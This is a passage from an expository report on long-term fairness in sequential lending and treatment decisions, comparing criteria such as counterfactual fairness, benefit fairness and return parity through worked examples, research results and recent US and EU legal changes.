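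*Counterfactual fairness over time* concerns individuals. It comes from Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*. Take a person with history $h_t$, meaning her group and her states, decisions and rewards so far. Let $a_t^{g}$ be the decision she would receive in year $t$ if she had belonged to group $g$ all along but had received the same earlier decisions. The criterion requires

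$$\Pr(a_t^{A}=a\mid h_t)=\Pr(a_t^{B}=a\mid h_t)\quad\text{for every decision } a.$$

The trial that motivated the work is a good example of where counterfactual fairness fits. Patients at risk of harm from opioids received a weekly call, and a reinforcement learning system chose between a short automated call, a longer recorded one and 20 minutes with a counsellor, whose time was scarce. The system relied partly on the pain that patients reported. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain. The system could therefore give Hispanic patients too few calls with a counsellor, even if it never saw their ethnicity. Counterfactual fairness requires the system to make the same decision it would have made if the patient had belonged to another group.

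*Benefit fairness* compares people by what they stand to gain. Lear and Zhang take it from later work by Plecko and Bareinboim. Let $\Delta_g(s)$ be the expected gain in qualifications for someone in group $g$ and state $s$ if the lender approves her, minus her expected gain if it refuses. The criterion is

$$\pi_A(\text{approve}\mid s)=\pi_B(\text{approve}\mid s')\quad\text{whenever}\quad \Delta_A(s)=\Delta_B(s').$$

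Benefit fairness suits medicine because the two people it compares may be in different states, and a treatment may be equally likely to help patients with different symptoms. Qualification gain parity, which Lear and Zhang use as their long-term goal, instead compares the groups' total gains.

### Why ignoring group membership is not enough

A lender can satisfy equal treatment by leaving group membership out of its rule. Counterfactual fairness requires more, because group membership may already have affected the applicant's state. Wang and colleagues prove that a policy is counterfactually fair if it uses only past decisions and the states and rewards that the person would have had in each group.

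Suppose the average credit score in the first year is 650 in group A and 600 in group B. A member of B with a score of 640 is 40 points above her group's average, so the method estimates that she would have scored 690 as a member of A. The lender bases its decision on the pair (690, 640), her scores as a member of A and as a member of B. A member of A with a score of 640 has the pair (640, 590). The two applicants have the same score, but a counterfactually fair lender may treat them differently. The lender has to know each applicant's group to calculate the pair.

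In later years, the method also takes into account the person's previous state and decision. It assumes that unrecorded influences add the same number of points whichever group she belongs to. This assumption works for a continuous score but not for two bands. In World T, 10 of every 100 low-band members of B rise after a loan, compared with 25 of every 100 in A. If the 10 who rose would also have risen as members of A, then so would 15 of the 90 who stayed in Low, but the records do not show which 15.

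Wang and colleagues measured counterfactual unfairness in simulations as the share of decisions that would change if a person's group changed. A policy that ignored group membership scored badly, and it scored worse the more group membership influenced states and rewards. Their own method did much better, but a policy that used all the information, including group membership, earned the highest total reward.

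### The criteria in Worlds T and R

The table applies the five criteria to two lending policies. It assumes that refused applicants stay in Low, that a loan makes no difference to anyone in High, and that a rise counts as a gain of 1 in both groups. "Hold A back" means refusing 60% of group A's applicants in Low and approving everyone else.

| Criterion | World T, approve everyone | World R, approve everyone | World T, hold A back | World R, hold A back |
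|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment in the same state | Met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Equal states | Not met | Met | Met | Not met |
| Return parity | Not met | Not met | Met | Met |
| Counterfactual fairness | Met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Benefit fairness | Met | Met | Met | Not met |

When the lender approves everyone, it meets equal treatment, counterfactual fairness and benefit fairness, since no decision depends on anything about the applicant. These criteria differ once the lender becomes selective. Suppose it approves everyone in year 1 but only the high band in year 2. It still treats people in the same band alike. In World T, however, 15 of every 100 members of B are refused a loan they would have received as members of A, so the lender violates counterfactual fairness. In World R, it satisfies counterfactual fairness because the groups move between bands in the same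 way. A lender that decides by credit band can therefore satisfy counterfactual fairness forever without addressing a reward disparity.

The same selective policy passes benefit fairness in both worlds, although in year 2 it lends only to people who gain nothing from a loan. Benefit fairness requires equal chances for people with equal gains, but it doesn't require the lender to prioritize those who would gain the most. It also doesn't limit how the lender treats the two low bands in World T relative to each other, because their gains from a loan differ (0.25 for a member of A and 0.10 for a member of B). A lender short of funds could give every low-band loan to A, which would produce more rises per loan and satisfy benefit fairness, but widen the gap.

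Lear and Zhang suggest defining the gain so that the benefit of a loan does not depend on group. In World T, this would mean counting a rise as 2.5 times as valuable for a member of B. Benefit fairness would then require equal treatment in Low, but B's members would climb no faster.

### Matching the criterion to the cause

If an auditor finds a *reward disparity*, she should first ask whether the reward is measured correctly. The opioid trial aimed to reduce self-reported misuse. If one group were less willing to report misuse, its rewards would look better than they were, and return parity would direct help to the wrong group. If the disparity is real, she should then ask whether anyone can remove it. In World R, removing it might mean charging B's members the same fees as A's. World R meets the equal states criterion every year and still has a gap of 0.833, so that criterion cannot detect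 the problem. Return parity does detect it, but a lender can also satisfy return parity by holding A back without changing the fees.

With a *transition disparity*, groups treated equally in the same state still end up in different states over time, as in World T. If each state is worth the same to both groups, the equal-states criterion is more useful because it measures this divergence directly, and satisfying it also gives return parity.

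With only a *starting disparity*, the criteria can eventually agree. Suppose half of A and none of B starts in High, and the groups have the same rewards and chances of moving. If the lender approves everyone, the difference between the groups' shares in High halves every year. The return gap, counting only returns from the given year onwards, falls from 0.833 in year 1 to 0.417 in year 2 and 0.052 in year 5. In World T, the gap calculated the same way grows from 0.833 to 1.07. Deng and colleagues make the general point that in fair environments, once the inherited difference has gone, a lender can treat the groups alike and also have equal states and returns.

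The criteria may still conflict while the groups are converging. In the first year of this example, loans raise low-band members of both groups with probability 0.25. All of B is in Low but only half of A is, so the average gain from loans is 0.25 in B and 0.125 in A. Lear and Zhang observe that benefit fairness is incompatible with equal direct policy effects when the groups differ in this way. To equalise the average gains, the lender would have to refuse half of B's low-band applicants, which would violate benefit fairness and make B catch up more slowly.

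The cause also determines whether a remedy that ignores group membership can help. Suppose a government pays everyone $p$ for each year they spend in Low. In World T, B's members spend more time in Low, so the payment narrows the gap to $0.833(1-p)$, which halves it when $p=0.5$. In World R, both groups spend the same time in Low and receive the same payments, so the gap stays at 0.833 whatever $p$ is.

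### When no policy can equalise returns

Return parity may be out of reach even if the lender is free to treat the groups differently. Chi and colleagues prove this with an example that has two states and no movement between them. Whatever the decision, people in the first state receive a reward of $c(1-\gamma)$ each year and stay there, and people in the second receive nothing and stay there. One group starts in the first state and the other in the second. Their returns are

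$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(1-\gamma)=c \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.$$

The gap is therefore $c$ under every pair of policies, and $c$ can be any positive number. With the report's discount factor of 0.8 and a reward of 1 a year, the gap is 5.

The groups in this proof have identical rewards and identical transitions. By Deng and colleagues' definition, the environment is perfectly fair, and the whole gap comes from where people started. So dynamics fairness does not guarantee that a starting disparity will fade, or that any policy can remove it, because both also require that people can leave the state they started in.

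The example is extreme because decisions have no effect. A more general check is to calculate the lowest and highest returns the lender could give each group. If the lender can use a different policy for each group and choose between policies at random, it can also achieve any return in between. Return parity with $\varepsilon=0$ is then possible exactly when the two ranges overlap. In World T, if refused applicants stay in Low, A's return can range from 0 to 1.667 and B's from 0 to 0.833, so parity is possible, but only at a return of 0.833 or below. If A's low-band members rose with probability 0.15 even without a loan, A's return could not fall below 1.154. The ranges would no longer overlap, and the smallest possible gap would be 0.321.

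### Whether unfair dynamics justify different treatment

Deng and colleagues argue that if the environment violates dynamics fairness, a decision-maker who wants equal long-run well-being has to treat the groups differently to compensate the disadvantaged one. If the environment satisfies dynamics fairness, they want different treatment kept to a minimum, partly because such treatment could widen the gap.

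Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, give an ethical argument for the same conclusion. They distinguish criteria for the decision process from criteria for its outcome, and object that a process that ignores group membership can reproduce existing inequality. Their example is a bank that lends only to wealthy people. Its decisions may be very accurate, because wealthy borrowers can repay even when an investment fails, but people from poorer families never get the chance to invest. Schwöbel and Remmers think automated decisions should actively improve conditions for groups that have suffered discrimination. They ask decision-makers to state their ethical goal, the metric they will use and the long-term effects they expect.

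The argument against compensation is that it can be unfair to individual applicants. In World T, half of A is in Low in the long run. A lender that favours B's low-band applicants would turn away members of A who are in the same band, did nothing to cause the disparity, and aren't helped by their group's higher average return. Counterfactual fairness rules out such refusals because they would be based on the applicant's group.

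Supporters of compensation can reply that this protection preserves the gap. Suppose loans matter only in Low and refused applicants stay there. A counterfactually fair lender in World T must give each member of B the decisions she would have got as a member of A, but each loan in Low gives her a smaller chance of rising than it would if she were in A. Any lending in Low therefore leaves B behind, so the lender can achieve return parity only by refusing everyone there. Lear and Zhang report a similar conflict from earlier work by Hu and colleagues, which found that forbidding any direct effect of group membership on decisions can hinder long-term fairness.

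However, Deng and colleagues' claim that different treatment is *necessary* is too strong as a general rule. Their theorem shows how to recognise an unfair environment, but it does not itself establish the need for compensation. Equal treatment can still produce return parity if two disparities cancel, as when B's members climb more slowly but High is worth twice as much to them. Different treatment may also be of little use. A lender that already approves everyone cannot offer B a better decision, so it could narrow the gap through approvals only by refusing some of A. Helping B would require other measures, such as lower fees or support after the loan.

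The two sides are also closer than they seem. A counterfactually fair lender may approve a member of B with a score of 640 while refusing a member of A with the same score, on the grounds that group membership lowered the first applicant's score. This compensates her for how the environment has already affected her, but the criterion forbids compensating her for how it will affect her after the decision. The criterion also leaves out the effects of the lender's past discrimination, because the imagined member of A has received the same earlier decisions. If a woman in B is in Low only because the lender kept refusing her, the criterion treats her as if she would have been in Low anyway.

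How far to correct her score depends on why it is lower. If her group under-reports pain, or if a credit score leaves out rent she always paid, the correction makes the record more accurate. If the lower score accurately reflects a higher risk of default, treating her as a 690 could give her a loan she cannot repay. In medicine, the same rule could prevent a doctor from giving extra care to a patient who is sicker because of her group, since the doctor would have to treat her as if she were as healthy as she would have been in another group.

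### Closing the gap or helping the worse-off group

Return parity limits the difference between the groups, not how well either of them does. The table compares four ways of changing World T.

| Change in World T | A's return | B's return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.667 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Refuse 60% of A's low band | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0 |
| Double everyone's chance of rising | 2.500 | 1.429 | 1.071 |
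| Raise B's chance of rising to A's | 1.667 | 1.667 | 0 |

If the gap is the only criterion, refusing members of A is as good as improving B's chance of rising, and doubling everyone's chance is worse than doing nothing. But doubling everyone's chance increases B's return by 71%. A planner who wanted the worse-off group to do as well as possible would rank improving B's chance first, doubling everyone's chance second, and refusing members of A tied with doing nothing for last.

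Chi and colleagues' goal of a high average return discourages holding A back when there is another way to narrow the gap, but it does not help if the lender can only change its approvals. To bring the gap in World T down to 0.4, for example, the lender would have to approve only about 65% of A's low-band applicants, and B would gain nothing. Equal states has the same weakness. Deng and colleagues adapted PETS, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, to aim for equal states, and found that it narrowed the return gap by lowering the advantaged group's returns.

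The gap itself can still matter. If the groups compete for the same houses, B's members may be no better able to buy one even when their incomes rise, if A's rise faster. For something like pain relief, which one patient can have without taking it from another, it is harder to see what anyone gains from making the better-off group worse off. A lender that adopts return parity can avoid this by also requiring that no group's return fall below its present level. Under that requirement, approvals alone could not close the gap in World T, and the lender would have to look for other ways to help B.

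### Legal limits on treating groups differently

**Lending in the United States.** The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, national origin and several other characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction. It makes an exception for special purpose credit programs, which can reserve credit for a disadvantaged group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes regulations under the Act, narrowed this exception in April 2026. Under its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a for-profit lender may not use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for such a program. It may use another protected characteristic, such as religion, only if it has evidence that each borrower would otherwise be denied credit because of that characteristic. The new ban does not cover non-profit programs or those that federal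 or state law authorises.

A bank that discovers a racial transition disparity therefore cannot respond by making approval easier for the disadvantaged race. Counterfactual fairness also poses a legal problem, because Wang and colleagues' method needs the applicant's group to calculate her corrected score, and the CFPB's commentary on the rule allows no protected characteristic except age as a variable in a statistical credit score.

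The rule also removes the "effects test" for disparate impact, under which a neutral policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group without a legitimate justification. The Supreme Court has accepted such claims in employment and housing but has never ruled on them under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the new rule, a lender in World T that treats everyone in the same band alike does not violate the Act merely because the gap between groups grows. It could offer extra support to everyone in Low, but it may not use a neutral criterion, such as neighbourhood, as a proxy intended to favour or disfavour a protected group.

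The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Two lawsuits challenge it. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington, D.C. in May, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

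**Employment in the United States.** Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. From 1979, Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines described when an employer could adopt a voluntary affirmative action plan. The EEOC voted to rescind them on 29 June 2026. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, explains that employers can no longer defend later actions by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith. The EEOC cited a recent Supreme Court decision, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. Djuric (2026), in *US federal*, describes the decision as applying Title VII to all individuals regardless of their group.

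The rescission does not overturn the Supreme Court's decisions in *Weber* and *Johnson*, as J. J. Keller points out in *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026). Those decisions upheld particular voluntary plans, one for Black workers and one for women. An employer can still rely on the decisions in court, but with more legal risk than before.

EU law leaves more room for compensation. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 allows member states to adopt specific measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin. Because the permission applies to governments, it does not by itself entitle a private lender to set different approval rules for different groups. Schwöbel and Remmers give another European example, quotas for women on company boards.

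A 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act added Article 4a, which allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Providers must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The duty to delete could be awkward for a lender with a transition disparity, because the lender can detect it only by following members of each group from one year to the next.

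## How a rule that is fair at each step can widen or narrow the gap

An organisation that is not allowed to favour one group can still help everyone in a given state, or apply a single-step fairness test to its decisions every year. Either approach can narrow the gap between groups, widen it or leave it unchanged.

### Three support policies in World T

In World T, members of B rise from Low more slowly than members of A. Suppose the lender goes on approving everyone, and a government can fund one of three programmes:

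- **Help in Low** coaches everyone in Low. It raises the chance of rising from 0.25 to 0.50 for A and from 0.10 to 0.25 for B.
- **Help for B** gives the same coaching to B alone.
- **Help in High** insures everyone in High against setbacks, which cuts the chance of falling to Low from 0.25 to 0.05 in both groups.

If $u$ is the chance of rising and $f$ the chance of falling, the return of someone who starts in Low is $4u/(0.2+0.8u+0.8f)$.

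| Programme | A's return | B's return | Return gap | B's return as a share of A's | Long-run gap in shares in High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.667 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 50% | 21 points |
| Help in Low | 2.500 | 1.667 | 0.833 | 67% | 17 points |
| Help for B | 1.667 | 1.667 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Help in High | 2.273 | 1.250 | 1.023 | 55% | 17 points |

Help in Low adds 0.833 to both returns, so the gap does not change. The coaching adds more to A's chance of rising than to B's, but each extra percentage point is worth more to B, whose members would otherwise wait longer in Low. Only Help for B closes the gap, and it does so by treating people in the same band differently.

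Help in High treats everyone in the same band alike but still widens the gap. Members of A reach High sooner and more often, so they benefit more from anything that improves High. Their return rises by 0.606 and B's by 0.417.

By other measures, though, Help in High reduces inequality. B's return rises from 50% to 55% of A's, and the long-run gap between their shares in High shrinks from 21 points to 17. But the gap in shares first grows to 32 points in year 6, and stays wider than it would have been without the programme until year 17.

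An auditor therefore has to choose the measure before she compares policies. One weakness of the ratio is that it depends on where the reward scale starts. If a year in Low were worth 1 and a year in High 2, every return would be 5 higher and the gaps between returns would stay the same. But Help in High would now lower B's return from 87.5% to 85.9% of A's.

### When passing a test lowers credit scores

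Single-step tests affect the gap through the lender's approvals rather than through support. Liu and colleagues studied what happens to credit scores after a lender adopts one. In their model, the lender chooses the most profitable pair of score thresholds, one for each group, that passes the test. Borrowers' scores then rise or fall, and the model ends after that round. The groups start with different scores, but people with the same score are equally likely to repay whatever their group, so there is no transition disparity.

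The main tool is the *outcome curve*, which plots the average change in a group's score against the share of the group that the lender approves. The lender approves applicants with the highest scores first. The curve rises as long as a loan is expected to raise the next borrower's score, then falls, and may drop below zero. Liu and colleagues call a result below zero *active harm*. They call it *relative harm* when the group does worse than it would have under a lender that only maximized profit.

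In the table of approvals in the first section, 40 of group B's 100 applicants are in the high band, where 90% would repay, and 60 are in the low band, where 40% would. Suppose a repayment adds 75 points to a score and a default subtracts 150. A loan then raises a high-band borrower's score by 52.5 points on average and lowers a low-band borrower's by 60. Group B's outcome curve peaks at +21 when the lender has approved the whole high band, then falls by 0.6 for each further percentage point of the group approved, reaching zero at an approval rate of 75%. Demographic parity with group A requires a rate of 80%, which would lower group B's average score.

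| How the lender passes the test | A's average change | B's average change | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, approve the high band only | +42 | +21 | +21 |
| Demographic parity, approve 40 more of B | +42 | −3 | +45 |
| Demographic parity, refuse 40 of A | +21 | +21 | 0 |
| Equality of opportunity, approve 45 more of B | +42 | −6 | +48 |
| Equality of opportunity, refuse about 27 of A | +28 | +21 | +7 |

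Passing the same test can more than double the growth of the gap or stop it, depending on whom the lender approves or refuses. In this example, the lender's choice depends on the sizes of the groups. Suppose the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. On average, it earns 0.5 on a high-band loan and loses 2 on a low-band loan. To equalize approval rates, it can refuse profitable loans to A or make unprofitable ones to B. Lending more to B is cheaper if A has more than four times as many members as B, that is, if B makes up less than 20% of applicants.

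Lending more to B costs the lender more under equality of opportunity than under demographic parity, because only 40% of the low-band borrowers the lender approves count towards the test. It is cheaper than refusing members of A only if B's share is less than about 13%. So if B's share is 18%, the lender approves low-band members of B under demographic parity, and B's average score falls. Under equality of opportunity, the lender instead refuses a third of A's high band, and B's average still rises by 21.

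Liu and colleagues proved general versions of these results. If every loan the lender expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score, then maximizing profit never lowers a group's average score. Demographic parity and equality of opportunity can each raise that average, leave it unchanged or lower it, and both can lower it for the disadvantaged group when that group is small. Neither test is always safer. But when the groups' score distributions have the same shape and one is shifted lower, demographic parity lowers the disadvantaged group's average for some group sizes at which equality of opportunity raises it.

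Equality of opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 20 of that group's 100 applicants are certain to repay and the other 80 are certain to default. Of the other group's 100 applicants, 50 are certain to repay and 50 have an even chance. A lender that maximizes profit approves only the certain repayers. It therefore approves everyone in the disadvantaged group who would repay, but only two thirds of those in the other group, because 25 of the applicants it refuses there would have repaid. With the profits and losses above, the most profitable way to satisfy equality of opportunity is to refuse a third of the disadvantaged group's certain repayers.

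Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing white and Black borrowers and using the same changes of +75 and −150 points. They let the chance of repaying at a given score differ by race, as it did in the data. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equality of opportunity gave Black borrowers about the same result as profit maximization. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent so cautiously that neither test increased lending enough to cause active harm.

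These results assume that the lender reads scores correctly. If it underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends that group too little, and a test that makes it lend more is more likely to help. The model also assumes that a refusal does not change a person's score on average, so it may understate what refused applicants lose.

Instead of either test, Liu and colleagues suggest setting the disadvantaged group's threshold to raise its average score as much as possible, within a limit on the profit the bank gives up. Under this rule, the bank would approve nobody in the table's low band. It could approve borrowers who can expect to gain from a loan, even if it expects to lose money on that loan. To use the rule, the bank needs a reliable forecast of how loans affect scores.

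### Decisions that help and decisions that discourage

Zhang and colleagues modeled repeated decisions, with transitions that can differ by group, and tracked the qualified share of each group until it stopped changing. A one-round model cannot show these long-run effects.

Write $T_{yd}$ for the chance that someone is qualified in the next round. The index $y$ is 1 if she is qualified now, and $d$ is 1 if the lender approves her; otherwise each is 0. If $q_t$ is the share of a group that is qualified, and the lender approves a share $k_1$ of the qualified and $k_0$ of the unqualified, then

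$$q_{t+1} = q_t\big[k_1T_{11}+(1-k_1)T_{10}\big] + (1-q_t)\big[k_0T_{01}+(1-k_0)T_{00}\big].$$

The first term counts people who stay qualified and the second counts people who become qualified. The lender changes $k_1$ and $k_0$ from round to round because it picks the most profitable thresholds for the current population.

In the *leg-up* case, approval makes both qualified and unqualified people more likely to be qualified next time, perhaps because a loan pays for training. In the *lack of motivation* case, approval makes them less likely to be qualified next time, perhaps because people who are approved anyway see less reason to make an effort. World T is a leg-up case if refused applicants in Low stay there, since a loan helps people in Low and makes no difference to people in High.

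Zhang and colleagues analyzed both cases, assuming that scores reflect qualification equally well in both groups and only the transitions differ. They proved that demographic parity and equality of opportunity never widen the long-run gap in qualification in the leg-up case and never narrow it in the lack of motivation case. In both cases, the group that would have been behind without a fairness test never overtakes the other. The proof applies when each group's share of qualified people can settle at only one level.

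One of their examples illustrates the leg-up case. The groups are the same size, and the lender gains as much from approving a qualified person as it loses from approving an unqualified one. Scores average 5 for qualified people and −5 for unqualified people, with a standard deviation of 5 for both. The chances of being qualified in the next round are as follows.

| Present situation | Group A | Group B |
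|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, refused | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Unqualified, approved | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Qualified, refused | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Qualified, approved | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Solving the equations for these values gives the long-run shares.

| Test | Qualified in A | Qualified in B | Gap | Share of qualified people approved, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 26% | 53 points | 95% and 68% |
| Equality of opportunity | 73% | 34% | 39 points | 86% and 86% |
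| Demographic parity | 68% | 41% | 27 points | 77% and 93% |

Without a test, the lender sets a stricter threshold for B, because a given score is weaker evidence that someone is qualified when fewer people in their group are. The lender therefore turns away many qualified members of B, who then find it harder to stay qualified. This keeps the share of qualified people in B low and the threshold strict.

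Equality of opportunity breaks this cycle by imposing the same threshold on both groups, so the lender approves 86% of qualified people and 18% of unqualified people in each. In every round, about 67% of B's qualified members stay qualified and 17% of its unqualified members become qualified, so B's qualified share settles at $0.17/(0.17+0.33)$, or 34%. Demographic parity goes further by giving B a lower threshold than A. Part of the narrowing comes from A's decline, however. Under demographic parity, B's qualified share rises by 15 percentage points and A's falls by 10.

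When approval discourages people, the same tests widen the gap. In one of the randomly chosen examples that Zhang and colleagues report, the gap was 18 points without a test, 21 under equality of opportunity and 28 under demographic parity. The tests led the lender to approve more people from the group that was behind, and approval made those people less likely to be qualified later. Zhang and colleagues recommend support after approval, which could offset this effect.

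A gap can also arise when both groups respond to decisions in the same way but their scores are distributed differently. Suppose qualified people score alike in both groups, but unqualified members of B tend to score lower than those of A. The lender then rarely approves an unqualified member of B by mistake. In the leg-up case this puts B behind, because mistaken approvals help people become qualified. If the lender's profit on a good loan is large enough relative to its loss on a bad one, equality of opportunity always narrows this gap. Demographic parity either narrows it or puts A behind instead. In one example, the gap fell from 26 points to 17 under equality of opportunity and to 0.2 under demographic parity.

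A lender that chooses the most profitable thresholds that pass a fairness test may be stricter than is good for its applicants. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in the leg-up case, lower thresholds that pass the same test lead to more qualified people in both groups. The lender gives up profit in the current round but may not lose profit in the long run, because its later applicants will be better qualified.

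All of this depends on knowing the transitions, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge are extremely hard to measure. If approval helps unqualified people but makes qualified people complacent, or the reverse, small changes in the transitions can reverse the result. The shares may not settle at all. In a simulation based on reoffending data, where the decision was to detain someone, rates kept swinging between two levels in 29% of the sets of transitions in which detention made later offending less likely.

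### Breaking an equality that would have come about anyway

Demographic parity can keep two groups from becoming equally qualified when they would have done so without any fairness test. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, found that this can happen even when both groups respond to decisions in the same way.

Their institution knows who is qualified. Without a fairness rule, it accepts every qualified person and nobody else. If a larger share of A than of B is qualified, it can equalize acceptance rates by rejecting some qualified members of A (*under-acceptance*) or by accepting some unqualified members of B (*over-acceptance*). The more profitable choice depends on the sizes of the groups, as it did for the lender above. If accepting a qualified person earns 1 and accepting an unqualified one loses 4, the institution chooses over-acceptance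 when A makes up more than 80% of the population.

Mouzannar and colleagues assume that people respond to the acceptance rates of qualified and unqualified people in their own group. Suppose that, without a test, 80% of qualified people stay qualified each year and 40% of unqualified people become qualified. The qualified share of each group then approaches two thirds, whatever it was at the start, and the gap between the groups shrinks by 60% a year.

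Now suppose the institution adopts over-acceptance, and accepting unqualified people has two effects. Those it accepts make no progress that year. Qualified members of the same group also lose some of their motivation, and their chance of staying qualified falls by 0.6 percentage points for every 1% of the group that the institution accepts without qualifications. If the gap is $\delta$ and a share $q$ of group B is qualified, the gap a year later is

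$$\delta' = \delta\,(0.8+0.6q).$$

The gap grows whenever more than a third of B is qualified. If 67% of A and 60% of B are qualified at the start, B's share falls to 33% and stays there. The institution passes the fairness test every year because it accepts 67% of each group. With under-acceptance in the same example, both groups would still end up two thirds qualified, because nobody responds to the rejection of qualified people.

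The last result holds more generally. Mouzannar and colleagues proved that if the groups would steadily converge without a test, they also become equal with under-acceptance, though the institution earns no more in any year and may earn less. They could not prove the same for over-acceptance.

Over-acceptance can still be profitable for the institution if it makes the groups equal much faster. With the profits above and A at 90% of the population, the theorem that guarantees this applies only if over-acceptance closes the gap 41 times as fast as the institution would without a test.

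Zhang and colleagues found a different condition. In their model, if scores reflect qualification in the same way in both groups, a test preserves an equality that would have come about without it. If they do not, the test breaks that equality. The two results are compatible because the models make different assumptions about behaviour. In theirs, a person responds only to the decision she receives, while in the example above, qualified members of B also respond to how many of their unqualified neighbours the institution accepts. To know whether equal approval rates are safe, a lender would therefore need to find out whether applicants pay attention to the decisions other people receive.

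More often, groups would not become equal on their own. Mouzannar and colleagues also studied such cases, in which a group that starts low or high stays that way. If qualified people are at least as likely to be qualified next year as unqualified people are, under-acceptance makes the groups equal from almost any starting point. But the combined population ends up no more qualified than it would have been without the test, and possibly less. Over-acceptance may fail to make the groups equal, but if it succeeds, the population ends up at least as qualified as before.

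Mouzannar and colleagues relate this to a long dispute over affirmative action in American universities. According to the *mismatch hypothesis*, admitting less-prepared students can reduce the number who eventually qualify. In their model, either side can be right, depending on whether over-acceptance narrows the gap between the groups.

### When a fairer policy also pays the lender

Lenders usually weigh fairness against profit on past data, where a fairer policy costs them something. Valdrighi and colleagues, in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask whether that cost persists once the policy has changed the applicants. Their lender chooses thresholds that minimize

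$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{lender's loss}+\lambda\times\text{unfairness},$$

where $\lambda$ is a fairness weight between 0 and 1. It applies the thresholds once, borrowers' scores change, and it applies the same thresholds again. The comparison uses only this second round. A weight is a poor choice if some higher weight would have given a result at least as good on both measures and better on one.

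Suppose again that the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. It breaks even on an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. If she repays, her chance next time might rise to 85%, and the lender could then expect to earn $0.85-4\times0.15=0.25$. If she defaults, the lender refuses her next time and earns nothing. Approving her now is therefore worth $0.8\times0.25=0.20$ in the second round, whereas refusing her is worth nothing if her chance stays at 80%. Even an applicant with a 79% chance would be worth approving, because the lender would expect to lose 0.05 now but, with the same improvement after a repayment, earn about 0.16 later.

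A lender that looks only at past data misses this second-round profit, so it sets stricter thresholds than would be most profitable. A fairness weight that lowers the disadvantaged group's threshold can correct this mistake. The result depends on which kind of unfairness the lender tries to reduce.

**Rawlsian fairness**, named after the philosopher John Rawls, minimizes the harm to the worse-off group. The lender gains nothing by refusing more of the better-off group, so a higher weight never reduces either group's approval rate. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, every weight below some positive value is a poor choice with this kind of fairness. The main condition is that approving a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves her, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than the state a refusal would leave her in. If the measure of unfairness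 counts only wrongful refusals, a refusal must also damage her score no more than a default would.

**Egalitarian fairness** minimizes the difference between the groups' costs. The lender can do this partly by refusing more members of the advantaged group, who then lose the chance to improve their records. The result that this rule narrows the gap holds only if the lender gains more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one, and if the disadvantaged group does not overtake the other.

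Valdrighi and colleagues tested both versions on American credit scores. In their test, 88% of applicants were white and 12% were Black. The lender earned 1 on a repaid loan and lost 5 on a default. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points, and a refusal lowered it by 50. Under Rawlsian fairness, the smallest reasonable weight depended on how much a repayment raised a score.

| Points gained by repaying | Smallest weight worth choosing | Black applicants' threshold at that weight |
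|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

With no fairness weight, the threshold for Black applicants was about 655. The threshold for White applicants stayed the same in all three cases. The more a repaid loan improves a borrower's record, the more the lender gains later by lending to people it would otherwise have refused.

Egalitarian fairness gave a different result with the same data and a gain of 75 points. It raised white applicants' threshold from about 600 to 700 at a fairness weight near 0.4. Because white applicants were the large majority, the lender's losses on them outweighed its gains on Black applicants, and its loss was lowest when that weight was zero.

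These results cover a single change in scores. They also leave out the lender's first-round loss, which is small when the threshold is just below the break-even point but grows as the threshold falls. An American lender could not legally adopt these policies, since they set different thresholds by race.

A lender that counts its mistakes can appear to do better because applicants have become less creditworthy. Valdrighi and colleagues found this in a simulation where scores could only fall, and only after a default. Higher fairness weights gave Black applicants more loans and left them less likely to repay on average. A lender that counted profits and losses on its loans saw no improvement.

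Measures of fairness can go wrong in the same way. Suppose every applicant in a group has a 50% chance of repaying a loan. If the lender approves them all, those who default drop to a 30% chance and the rest stay at 50%. If it refuses them all, everyone drops to 10%. In the next round, the lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance. If it approved the group in the first round, 40% of its next decisions would be mistakes, and 15% of the group would be refused although they would have repaid. If it refused the group in the first round, both figures would be 10%. A lender that judged itself by these figures would choose to refuse the whole group, leaving its members with a 10% chance of repaying instead of an average of 40%.

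## Finding a policy that narrows the gap

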